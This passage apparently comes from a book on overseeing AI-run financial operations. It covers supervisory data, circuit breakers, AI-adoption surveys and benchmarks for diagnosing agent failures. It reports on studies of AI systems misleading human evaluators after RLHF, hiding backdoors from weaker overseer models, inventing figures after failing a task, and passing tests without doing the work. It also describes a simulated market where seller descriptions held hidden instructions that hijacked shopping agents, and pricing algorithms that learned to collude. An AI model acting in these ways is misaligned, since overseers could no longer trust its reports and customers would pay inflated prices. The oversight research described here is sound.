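Supervisors of derivatives learned at about the same time that collecting data doesn't make it readable. After the crisis, in direct response to the missing links that Haldane had described, the G20 governments agreed that firms should report all privately traded derivatives to central databases called trade repositories. US firms began reporting at the end of 2012.

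In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said that the data weren't usable and that his staff couldn't find the "London Whale" in them. The Whale was a set of JPMorgan positions that grew large enough for other traders to notice and lost the bank about $6.2 billion in 2012. Because his staff couldn't find these positions even when looking for them, they had little chance of using the data to notice ones they didn't already know about.

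The main problem was inconsistent formatting. Suppose two banks report the same swap. One writes "USD 100m" and gives its partner's short name, and the other writes "100,000,000" and gives a full legal name with the branch. Without a shared reference number, a computer may count these as two swaps worth $200 million in total. The EU has required both sides to report since 2014, and many of the paired reports failed to match. Regulators gradually agreed on standard codes for firms, trades and products. The EU's rewritten format, with 203 fields for each trade, took effect in April 2024, about fifteen years after the G20's promise.

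AI should help a great deal with inconsistent records like these. Language models are fairly good at recognising when two differently worded records describe the same contract, and a supervisor can check a sample of their matches by hand. A supervisor with such a model in 2013 might have found the London Whale's trades without waiting for a decade of standard-setting.

It would not have found contracts that nobody had to report. The investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion. Archegos had used swaps to bet on a handful of shares through several banks, and each bank knew only about its own contracts. The US requirement to report swaps on individual shares began that November.

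Where the data are good enough, analysts have used them to explain market disruptions. Bank of England researchers used repository records to reconstruct how trading in the Swiss franc dried up in January 2015, when the Swiss central bank suddenly stopped holding the currency down. They published the work two years after the event, so it could inform later policy but not the response on the day.

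### Stopping the market without understanding it

A circuit breaker halts trading when a price moves too far too fast, whether or not anyone knows why. In 2010, a rule of this kind at the futures exchange stopped trading in the S&P 500 contract for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. The pause gave other buyers time to appear, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. After 147 days, there was still disagreement about what had caused the price move.

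US regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares and lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market from a 10% fall to 7%. The 2010 fall, at about 9%, had been too small to trigger the old rule. In March 2020 the market reached the new threshold on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. Investors knew that a pandemic had started, so they mostly needed time to work out what shares were worth.

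A rule that halts trading regardless of the cause can also halt trading that should continue. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some of the funds held shares that had also stopped trading or hadn't opened yet, which made it harder for traders to value the funds and bring their prices back into line. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within the week, after it had closed the market early on two days. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) give a likely reason in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. As a halt gets closer, investors who fear being locked in sell sooner, which brings on the halt.

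Fixing a fault in a trading system requires more understanding than halting the system does. On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital had new software installed on seven of its eight trading servers, but not the eighth. Old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order against the firm, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff guessed at the cause and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

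An AI reader might well have picked out those 97 emails in time for Knight to act, since its attention doesn't lapse after many routine alerts. Without that understanding, Knight's best move was to disconnect everything, but the firm had no procedure for doing so.

Members of the AI Consortium, a group of firms that the Bank of England convenes, suggested the same kind of safeguard, predefined circuit breakers, for some high-risk uses of AI, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 42% of 300 banking leaders surveyed in 31 countries lacked a defined "kill switch" for AI models that cross preset limits.

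Such limits work best when the danger is a sudden change in something easy to measure and stopping does little harm. The purchasing director could have her agent pause whenever a plant's prices rise more than 5% in a quarter. That would have caught the 9% rise in cardboard prices, but not a supplier who overcharged her by 4% for years.

### Where cheap analysis went

Flash crashes are rare, and economists have also measured how well investors understand companies in ordinary times by testing how well share prices predict later earnings. If cheaper computing helped investors understand companies, prices should have become better predictors.

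Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016) tested this in *Have financial markets become more informative?* For each year since 1960, they compared companies' share prices with what the companies earned up to five years later. In simplified form, they estimated

E(t+h) / A(t) = a + b × log(M(t) / A(t)) + c × E(t) / A(t) + error

Here E is earnings, A is the company's assets, M is the market value of its shares, and h is the number of years ahead. The equation includes current earnings because anyone can look those up, so the coefficient b captures what the price adds. They multiplied b by the standard deviation of log(M/A) across companies in that year and called the result price informativeness. Suppose b is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.6. A company whose log(M/A) is one standard deviation above average should then earn 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3 cents, more for each dollar of assets.

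For companies in the S&P 500, price informativeness rose over the decades at horizons of three to five years, which gives the optimistic view some support. The rise did not extend to US listed companies as a whole, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the changing mix of listed companies.

Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022) examined that mix in *Where Has All the Data Gone?* by dividing companies by size and by whether investors expected fast growth. The gain in informativeness came from large growth companies, while informativeness among small companies was flat or declining. A company's price can also become a better predictor because the company has become easier to predict. The divergence remained when they used a structural model to separate this effect from changes in how much investors had learned.

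Their explanation is that investors analyse companies where the analysis is profitable, and large growth companies had become a bigger part of the market. Suppose research reveals that a share is 1% underpriced. In a very large company, an investor might buy $50 million of shares before her own buying pushes up the price, and gain $500,000. In a small one, she might buy only $100,000 and gain $1,000. If the research costs $10,000, only the large company is worth researching. If better software reduces the cost to $2,000, the small company still isn't worth researching, and she'll probably spend the savings on more research into large companies.

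At $20, though, both would be worth it. The published results predate the widespread use of language models, so AI may yet reach the companies that earlier technology didn't. It would have to do the whole job much more cheaply, including obtaining information that small companies don't publish.

A price can also predict well without explaining anything. As Hayek argued, it can summarise what thousands of investors know even if none of them could say why it is right. The more useful lesson for an overseer is that investors had no reason to analyse small companies just because somebody needed to understand them. The same would apply to an AI-run operation whose failures harm outsiders. A public supervisor can choose to examine such companies and operations anyway, if it has the tools.

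### What supervisors and firms say about themselves

In April 2026, PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026), drawing on a Reuters story, reported that supervisors were falling further behind the institutions they oversee. The source is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 40% of the firms and 20% of the regulators had reached "advanced" adoption, meaning they were at least scaling up their use of AI.

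The survey can't show that this gap is widening, because it covers a single point in time and the centre's previous survey, from 2020, didn't include regulators. The size of the gap also depends on which firms and regulators are compared. More than half of the firms were fintechs, newer companies built around technology, and 47% of those reported advanced adoption, compared with 30% of traditional institutions. Among regulators, 33% of those in advanced economies and 10% of those in poorer countries reported advanced adoption, a difference at least as large as the overall gap between firms and regulators.

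A regulator can use AI without understanding what firms' AI does. In the survey, only 24% of the regulators collected data on how firms use AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. A regulator without this data may learn about a risky use only after something has gone wrong. Regulators and firms also differ over explainability. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 79% of regulators considered it critical or important to their objectives, while only 37% of firms were concerned about opaque models as an operational risk.

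The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 UK firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of these firms, 34% said they had "complete understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 46% said they had "partial understanding". The firms attributed the gaps in their understanding mostly to models they had bought from others.

The Bank of England and FCA published their next survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the most important systems and 39% of all systems, up from a third of all systems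 in 2024 and 17% in 2022. For important systems from outside suppliers, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

So firms seem to understand bought systems least, and they are buying more of them. The 77% shouldn't be compared with the 34% from two years earlier, because both the question and the respondents changed. In 2024 firms were asked how well they understood their AI overall, while in the later survey they were asked what they relied on for particular kinds of system. Legal 500 says that 196 firms took part in 2026 but that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed the full survey. Even if those 105 were a random sample, which they weren't, chance alone could move a figure like 77% by about eight points either way.

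Few of these firms have fully AI-run operations yet. About 80% of the 105 firms had deployed agents, but mostly to recommend actions that people then decided on and carried out. Only about two firms (2%) reported agents with broad autonomy. The surveys therefore describe how well firms understand AI while people still approve most of what it does.

At meetings in late 2025, several firms told the Bank of England that working out how a model turns inputs into outputs wasn't tenable for increasingly complex AI (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). They preferred to test and monitor results and to set limits on them. This replaces comprehension with verification. It may be the right choice for a bank that wants to know whether its fraud detector works, but a customer whose payment was blocked will still want a reason.

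Banks might readily accept that trade. In the survey that IT-Online reports, 63% of banking leaders said they would use a model with little or no transparency if it performed better than one they could explain. However, SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI products to banks, helped produce the survey, and the choice was hypothetical. The survey also found that 18% of banks had fully operational AI governance, whereas Lewis Silkin reports that 94% of UK respondents had firm-wide AI policies or standards. Both could be true, because writing a policy is much easier than making it work.

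A more basic problem with all these surveys is that nobody tested the answers. A firm that claims complete understanding may be able to explain any decision its model makes, or the manager who filled in the form may be overconfident. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that its figures are perceptions, not verified measurements, and that organisations interested in AI were probably more likely to respond. A better survey would measure the share of decisions that firms can explain on request.

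### Supervisors with AI of their own

Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global in 2026, argue that supervisors could catch up by using AI agents themselves. They expect agents to make markets more complex, but they also see a "powerful counterbalance" in agents that can label large amounts of data for regulators and spot unusual patterns as they appear.

CONSOB, the Italian market regulator, uses language software to look for misleading environmental claims in green bond documents, which has cut the analysis time from four hours to ten minutes. The same staff time could then cover 24 times as many documents. One central bank reported in an interview that it uses an agent to identify high-risk areas in the firms it supervises, and that a review that took a week now takes less than a day. The agent reportedly also finds issues that people might miss.

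These are large reductions in the effort of reading, roughly what optimists would predict. But Fernández and colleagues don't report how often the tools are wrong or how many real problems they miss. Finding a suspicious claim is also only an early step towards explaining it. The article's outside contributors include Digital Transformation Solutions, which owns a platform that catalogues supervisors' technology and so has some interest in a hopeful answer.

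In a survey of 148 supervisors cited by Fernández and colleagues, 54% said they couldn't adequately assess or oversee AI tools and models. Only 2%, or about three authorities, had generative AI in sustained use, while 30% of financial firms in a separate survey said they had fully deployed it. The two surveys use different categories, but firms are also ahead if deployment in only part of the organisation counts, by 73% to 18%.

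Fernández and colleagues identify data as the main bottleneck, because supervisors generally lack the detailed, immediate data that firms have. A better model would not give them that data. CONSOB could save so much time because companies already have to publish the documents it reads. But a supervisor who wants to know why a bank's agent refused a loan needs the agent's log, and if the bank bought the agent, the bank may have little more than the supplier's assurance.

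Firms and regulators may also depend on the same AI models. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 76% of firms and 48% of regulators used models from OpenAI. This raises the risk of shared blind spots, which Catalini and colleagues assumed in their model.

The FCA is about to try supervision with AI on a larger scale. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the regulator is building tools to oversee 60,000 firms whose anti-money-laundering controls become its responsibility in 2028, and an agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market trades. No investor would pay to analyse most of these firms, and no regulator could afford to have people read everything they submit. If the tools work, AI will have made it affordable to analyse firms even where there is no profit in doing so. The FCA could test the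 tools by having inspectors examine a random sample of the firms that its AI had passed.

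## Tests of how well AI explains the work of AI

Inspectors can be wrong about a firm too, so the FCA could learn only how often its tools agree with them. Since 2025, researchers have built stricter tests, in which an AI must diagnose a failure whose cause the researchers already know. Most tests use small teams of agents that answer research questions or repair software. These teams are much simpler than a purchasing department, but the scores are better evidence about comprehension than managers' opinions of their own understanding.

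### Naming the agent and naming the step

Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a multi-agent system to fail. The best-known test of it is Who&When (2025), a set of 184 logs of failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to figures cited in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), when the test launched, AI named the right agent about 54% of the time but the right step only about 14%.

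Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can speak many times in one log, so an AI can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. With four agents and 29 steps, a random guess gets the agent right 25% of the time and the step about 3% of the time. The agent's name is also less useful, because if the purchasing director learns only that her purchasing agent caused an overcharge, she still doesn't know what to change.

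*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much better scores on Who&When, with the method identifying the correct agent 72% of the time and the correct step 53% of the time. The method first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each mistake came from and what it affected, and checks whether a correct action at that point would have saved the run. The correct step was among the final candidates 83% of the time, and the method chose it in roughly two-thirds of those cases.

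Deng and colleagues also tried the simplest approach, giving the model the whole log and asking for the answer. The same 2026 model then found the right step only 18% of the time. Most of the improvement since launch therefore seems to come from the procedure rather than from better models. Deng and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, so the gap may be somewhat smaller if others ran the tests. Training can also help. *AgenTracer* describes a small model, trained on failures its developers had deliberately caused or replayed, that beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18%.

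### Five films or six

Deng and colleagues work through one of the Who&When logs, in which agents had to count the films that two top-ten rankings had in common. A browsing agent retrieved a table of rankings at step 12, and an assistant agent compared the lists at step 16. At step 19 the system answered five, but the correct answer was six.

An overseer would first notice the wrong answer at step 19, but that step only repeated a number. The mistake came at step 16, where the assistant put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten in place of *Demon Slayer* and so missed one match. The browsing agent's table was correct, though an overseer might suspect it. It ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below. The experts had marked step 16 as decisive, and correcting it would have produced the right count. To find the mistake, a reader has to compare one line of the table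 with what the assistant wrote four steps later.

Reading from the beginning and stopping at the first mistake isn't reliable either. An agent may mistype a web address at step 3 and correct it at step 4, with no effect on the result. Serious mistakes can be harder to notice. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that a traditional program throws an error where it fails, but an agent can continue without reporting one, and the effects of a bad early decision may appear many steps later.

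People who agree on the facts can also disagree about the cause. Suppose the film-counting system had a checking agent that approved the comparison at step 18. Deng and colleagues would still choose step 16, because they look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would choose step 18, because the run could still be saved until the checker missed the mistake. An engineer would probably want to fix both steps.

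Neither definition works well for a log in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026). An agent had to find two airflow figures from a YouTube video. Its attempts to scroll through a page kept failing, it never found the figures, and it answered with two invented numbers. The failed scrolling is the first visible error, but the agent might not have found the figures even if scrolling had worked. An overseer would worry most about the invented numbers. But the agent would also have failed the task by admitting that it had found nothing, so someone looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run could miss the invention.

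### Errors in long logs and faults in large systems

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI can find and classify every error in a log, rather than find one decisive step as in Who&When. Four people experienced in software and debugging marked 841 errors in 148 logs. The best model at launch scored 11% for correctly identifying both the location and type of errors. The logs averaged about 287,000 tokens for research tasks and 617,000 for software repairs, and some were too long for the models to take in at once.

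A person took 30 to 40 minutes to mark a log and earned $12.66 for it. An AI could read an average software log for about $1.23 at the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier for prospectuses, so ten AI readings would cost roughly as much as having one person mark a log.

Madvil and colleagues, who work for the evaluation company Deepchecks, tested their company's own tool, which has an AI judge each step separately and adds some checks of the run as a whole. Of the errors the tool reported, 62% on the research logs and 64% on the software logs matched the experts' marks. When the same model read each log in one go, only 15% and 1% matched, even after they excluded the logs that didn't fit. This measure is generous because it ignores missed errors. A tool that reported only one of six errors, and reported it correctly, would score 100%. On a measure that also counts missed errors, but ignores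 where they occurred, the tool scored 0.55 and 0.70 out of 1.

A list of errors also isn't an explanation. TRAIL logs contain nearly six errors on average, many of which make little difference to the result. Madvil and colleagues' tool by default fails a whole run if any step fails, and they admit that a trivial formatting slip can fail a run whose reasoning was correct. A director with such a list would know six things that went wrong in a negotiation but might not know which ones raised the price.

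OpenRCA tests how well AI models diagnose failures in large software systems, where a fault in one program can set off alarms in many others. Engineers call this kind of diagnosis root-cause analysis. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the test has 335 real failures and 68 gigabytes of system records, and that the best model at launch solved about 11% of the cases. Strong models still solve well under half, according to *DataTrace* (2026).

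*DataTrace* also describes a successor, OpenRCA 2.0, that marks both the cause and the path from it to the symptoms. On this stricter test, the AI reached many of its correct answers without correctly tracing how the fault produced the failure. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, examined the reasoning of six models on similar problems and catalogued 16 common kinds of failure, some of which predicted whether the final answer would be right.

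The same problem affects software repairs. *DataTrace* cites a study in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the repairs that passed their tests, depending on the model, came from a chaotic or unverified process. Passing a test verifies the repair but not the agent's account of the fault, so an overseer who relies on that account may learn something false.

| Test | Cases | How researchers know the answer | Best score at launch | Strong result from 2026 |
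|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, agent | 184 failed runs | Experts read the logs | About 54% | 72% |
| Who&When, step | The same 184 | Experts read the logs | About 14% | 53% |
| TRAIL, place and type | 148 logs, 841 errors | Four annotators marked the errors | 11% | 62% and 64% |
| OpenRCA | 335 failures | Real failures with known causes | About 11% | Well under half |

### When the marking is unfair, and when it is too kind

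A good analyst can lose marks when the answer key lists only one of several defensible answers. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked 289 logs and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that started by writing code. Suppose experts split evenly between two steps in 60% of logs, and the key keeps only one. An analyst who understood every run perfectly would then match the key in about half of those logs and score about 70% overall.

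In and colleagues conclude that earlier tests made AI look much worse at diagnosis than it is. When they asked models several times, the models' varied answers and reasons closely matched those of different experts. Their experts could mark as many steps as they liked and received no guidance about which strategy was correct, so some disagreement was inevitable. Chen and colleagues gave annotators a stricter definition and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the annotators discussed the uncertain cases, agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

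Missing records also make the tests unfair. Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. Chen and colleagues judged that such logs aren't enough to reliably identify the cause of the failure in at least 21% of the cases. They built a test called TraceElephant from 220 failed runs with complete records, including each agent's instructions and the messages it had received. Complete records raised the score for finding the right step from 17% to 30%. Letting the AI also rerun parts of the system raised it to 33%, though these reruns were fairly simple.

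Some of TRAIL's annotations are wrong. Madvil and colleagues found a log in which an agent repeatedly sent a malformed scroll command. The annotators blamed the tool at steps 4 and 5 and the model at steps 6 and 7, although the mistake was the same each time. An AI that correctly blamed the model at all four steps would lose marks on steps 4 and 5.

The tests also make the analysis easier than it would be in practice. In failure attribution, the AI is told that the run failed, and it is often given the correct answer to the task as well. Without the correct answer, the 30% score on TraceElephant fell to 26%. The purchasing director isn't told which of the week's four thousand contracts went wrong, or what a fair price would have been.

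Errors are also far more common in the tests than in most working operations. In TRAIL logs, 29% of steps contain at least one error, and about 84% of the steps that Madvil and colleagues' tool flagged did contain one. If only 1% of steps contained errors and the tool was equally good at telling good steps from bad, only about 12% of its flags would be correct, and the director would have to dismiss about seven false alarms for every real error.

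Researchers can be more certain which step caused a failure if they cause it themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failed runs. Its builders replayed the start of a successful run and then inserted an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the errors that turned success into failure. This removes most of the doubt about the cause, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. With the same model, the simple whole-log approach found 18% of the decisive steps in Who&When and 70% in a sample of 300 runs from *Who&When Pro*. Deng and colleagues' method found 80%, but it named the type of error correctly only 41% of the time.

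### A weaker overseer against a stronger opponent

Nobody wrote the logs in these tests to mislead the reader. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case, in which an AI does try to mislead, by having language models play games against each other. One model, the Guard, acts as the overseer, and a typically more capable model, the Houdini, tries to get past it. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a security flaw in a program and the Guard looks for it. The other games are Debate, which again has two AI systems and a judge; Mafia, a party game about exposing hidden killers; and Wargames, set in a simulated conflict.

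Engels and colleagues gave each model an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have, for each role in each game. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

Equal scores give the Guard a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 9%.

Each model also has a general score, based on people's votes on which chatbot gives better answers. As the general score increases, the score in a game stays flat at first, while models are too weak to play well. It then rises in a straight line and flattens again when extra ability stops helping. The slope of the rise can differ between the two roles. Suppose 100 more general points are worth 100 game points to a Houdini but only 60 to a Guard, the overseer, and the two start with equal game scores. If both models gain 200 general points, the Houdini gains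 200 game points and the Guard gains 120, so the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 39%. If the slopes were reversed, the Guard's chance would rise.

A weak overseer could also supervise a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues calculated that, against a system 400 general points above the first overseer, such chains would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

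These figures give reason to doubt that a weak AI can reliably supervise a much stronger one, but they depend heavily on the game. Real overseers can often change the rules, as the director would if she demanded a single delivered price per box. General scores based on chatbot votes are also a rough measure of ability. A Guard that finds a hidden flaw has verified that a program is unsafe, which is only part of explaining the program. The difference in slopes is probably the most useful result, because overseers can measure in their own work whether the next generation of models helps the reader or the writer more.

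### What people learn from the explanation

A person still has to understand a correct diagnosis, and people are poor judges of how well they have done so. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave explanations of an AI's individual decisions to 147 people without technical training. Their confidence that they understood the system fell after the researchers examined their understanding.

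Some explanations improve understanding, though not always in the way an overseer needs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Seeing the workings of a simple model helped people predict its estimates. But seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

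Explanations can also make people too trusting. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. Training models to win the approval of human judges can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), models trained this way didn't get better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems. This supports the earlier worry that an AI trained to satisfy its scorers will first learn to persuade them.

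AI helps people more when it points to something they can check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that people caught about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written criticisms. They could compare each criticism with the original text. Similarly, an AI that told the director which two contracts to compare would probably help her more than one that gave her a fluent account of the whole quarter.

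In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers did tasks with an unfamiliar software library and then took a quiz. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who mainly had it write the code.

None of these experiments asked people to explain an operation run by agents. To test this directly, researchers could give one group of overseers the agents' logs and an AI's account of them, and give a second group only the logs. Both groups would predict what would happen if one thing changed, and the researchers would rerun the agents with that change to check the predictions. The difference in accuracy between the groups would show how much the account improved overseers' understanding.

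### Longer runs

In about a year and a half, the score for finding the right step in Who&When rose from about 14% to 53%, and TRAIL scores rose even faster. But the logs in a test stay the same length, while firms give agents longer and larger jobs. To judge whether diagnosis is keeping pace, we need to know how accuracy changes as logs get longer.

Deng and colleagues' method found the decisive step in 46% of Who&When logs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17% of those with 33 to 130. Some decline is expected, because picking one step out of 80 is harder than picking one out of 20. The 17% rate is still far better than guessing, but it means the overseer gets a wrong answer five times out of six. Disagreement among experts could explain part of the decline, but to explain most of it, experts would have to disagree much more about long logs than about short ones.

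An answer that is a few steps off may still be good enough, since a person can read the steps around it. Allowing an error of up to three steps raises the method's overall score on Who&When from 53% to 72%. But that allowance covers as many as seven steps, most of a ten-step log, so it makes the largest difference on short logs, which a person could easily read in full.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems that Chen and colleagues tested. In Magentic-One, a central agent plans the work and directs a fixed team. The AI found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. A bad plan at the start may cause no visible trouble until much later. The other two systems did not show this pattern, so how the agents are organised seems to matter as well as the length of the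 run.

Longer logs may not make individual errors harder to locate. Madvil and colleagues' tool correctly located 82% of the errors it reported in the research logs and 86% in the software logs, although the software logs were about twice as long on average. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, accuracy would plausibly hold up in longer logs if the tool can check each step mostly without reference to the others. The cost of running it would then grow roughly in proportion to the length of the log, and a lower cost of reading each step could offset that growth.

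On this evidence, AI can probably keep finding faults that show up within a single step as operations grow. It hasn't yet shown that it can do the same for causes spread across many steps. Better models alone haven't been enough. On TRAIL, the best model reading whole logs in 2025 scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on software repairs, and a newer model scored 15% and 1% in 2026. This is a concern because better models let agents take on longer jobs even if nobody improves diagnosis. But researchers found much better diagnostic procedures within about a year, and others can copy them.

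A useful measure would be the run length at which an AI finds the cause of a failure half the time. For Deng and colleagues' method on Who&When, that length is probably between ten and twenty steps. If the length an AI could diagnose doubled every year while the length of a typical run quadrupled, an AI that could diagnose a typical 20-step run today could handle 160 steps in three years, when the typical run would have 1,280. None of these tests yet tracks both lengths over time, so the actual growth rates are unknown.

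Dividing long runs into parts helps, but it can also obscure the cause of a failure. Deng and colleagues' method uses the full text of one part of a long log, together with summaries of the others. Without this division, its score on Who&When falls from 53% to 45%. But if the film table and the faulty comparison had been in different parts, a summary might have correctly stated that the browsing agent had retrieved the domestic ranking without including which film was tenth.

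## Trade between machines, simulated and real

The logs in these tests came from a single operator, so a reader who distrusted a summary could check it against the full text. When the manufacturer's purchasing agent deals with a supplier's agent, each company keeps its own half of the record. How much a third party could learn depends on which records each stage of the deal produces and who holds them.

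*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where agents for customers buy from agents for restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent might search for restaurants with empanadas and free parking, message a few of them, receive priced offers and pay for one. Each step is a message with fixed fields.

| Stage | What the record holds | What an overseer may still need |
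|---|---|---|
| Search | The query, any constraints and the names returned | Why the agent wrote to some businesses and ignored others |
| Messages | The recipient and the full text | Whether the claims in the text are true |
| Order proposal | Items, quantities and prices | The lowest price the seller would have taken |
| Payment | Which proposal the agent accepted, and the payment method | Whether the purchase met the customer's need |

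Few human purchases leave this much of a record. Someone who phones a restaurant to ask about parking usually leaves no record of the question, or of the restaurants she considered but didn't phone.

Real payments leave less of a record than simulated ones. The most widely used payment system built for agents is x402, which went live in May 2025. Hodge (2026) explains how it works in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracking firm TRM Labs. A program asks a server for something, and the server replies with a price. The program then repeats the request with a signed permission to take the money. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the permission and posts the transfer to a blockchain, a public ledger. Anyone can then see the amount, the time and the two account addresses, but the ledger doesn't show what the buyer asked for or which other sellers it considered.

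Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes card payments in which an agent sends a spending request, a person approves it, and the agent receives a single-use card number or token. The customer can see a history of what the agent spent, but the public can't.

### The first offer wins

The larger version of Bansal and colleagues' market has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, and the purchase counts as a success only if it includes all of them. They score a purchase as

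utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $12 on average, the value is $24. An $11 meal at a restaurant with parking scores 24 − 11 = 13, while the same meal at one without parking scores −11. The two payment records would look alike apart from the restaurant's name. The researchers could tell them apart because they had generated every customer's needs and every menu themselves.

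When the agents received the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did much worse at comparing offers. Agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third almost never. Customers' total utility also fell when agents received 100 search results instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare more offers before choosing.

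A reader of any one log would probably notice nothing wrong, because the agent asked a question, got an acceptable offer and paid. The bias toward early offers appears only when somebody sorts thousands of purchases by the order in which offers arrived. AI could do this quickly if the records have accurate times. In a real market, the fastest sellers might also be the cheapest, so an overseer would have to separate the effect of speed from that of quality, for example by delaying some offers at random. If an agent pays before a second offer arrives, the log contains no other price to compare. The 9% rise in cardboard prices at one plant could have started this way, if a cheaper supplier's agent replied a few seconds too late.

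Deception by sellers was easier to see. Some businesses in the simulation claimed false awards, and others hid instructions in their descriptions that told agents to avoid competitors. These instructions often led GPT-4o and small open models to send all their payments to the cheating business, but hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor could find the instructions by reading the descriptions, but would need to check with whoever gives an award to find out whether it was real.

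A completed payment is weak evidence that a purchase went well. Visa tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks in which the agent had to find out what a customer needed. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. About 23% of all runs therefore ended in a purchase that either didn't suit the customer or was made with too little information to tell whether it would.

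### High prices without a message

The competition authority in the cardboard example wants to know whether the suppliers' agents have settled on one price. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) showed that pricing programs can do this without communicating.

In their basic simulation, two firms sell competing products, and a separate program sets each firm's price. The programs use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of the long-run profit to expect from each price in each situation. The situation is simply the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, and the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round the program updates the entry it has just used:

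new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast each program learns, and δ (0.95) sets how much weight it gives to later rounds. The programs choose mostly at random at first and settle into stable behavior after hundreds of thousands of rounds.

Calvano and colleagues found that profits usually rose 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. For example, if the firms would earn $100 under competition and $150 as a monopoly, they would usually end up with $135 to $145.

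High prices can arise without collusion, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its own price, and both returned to the old level over the next several rounds. Each program had learned to punish the other for cutting its price, and the forced cut almost always lost the firm that made it more money than it gained.

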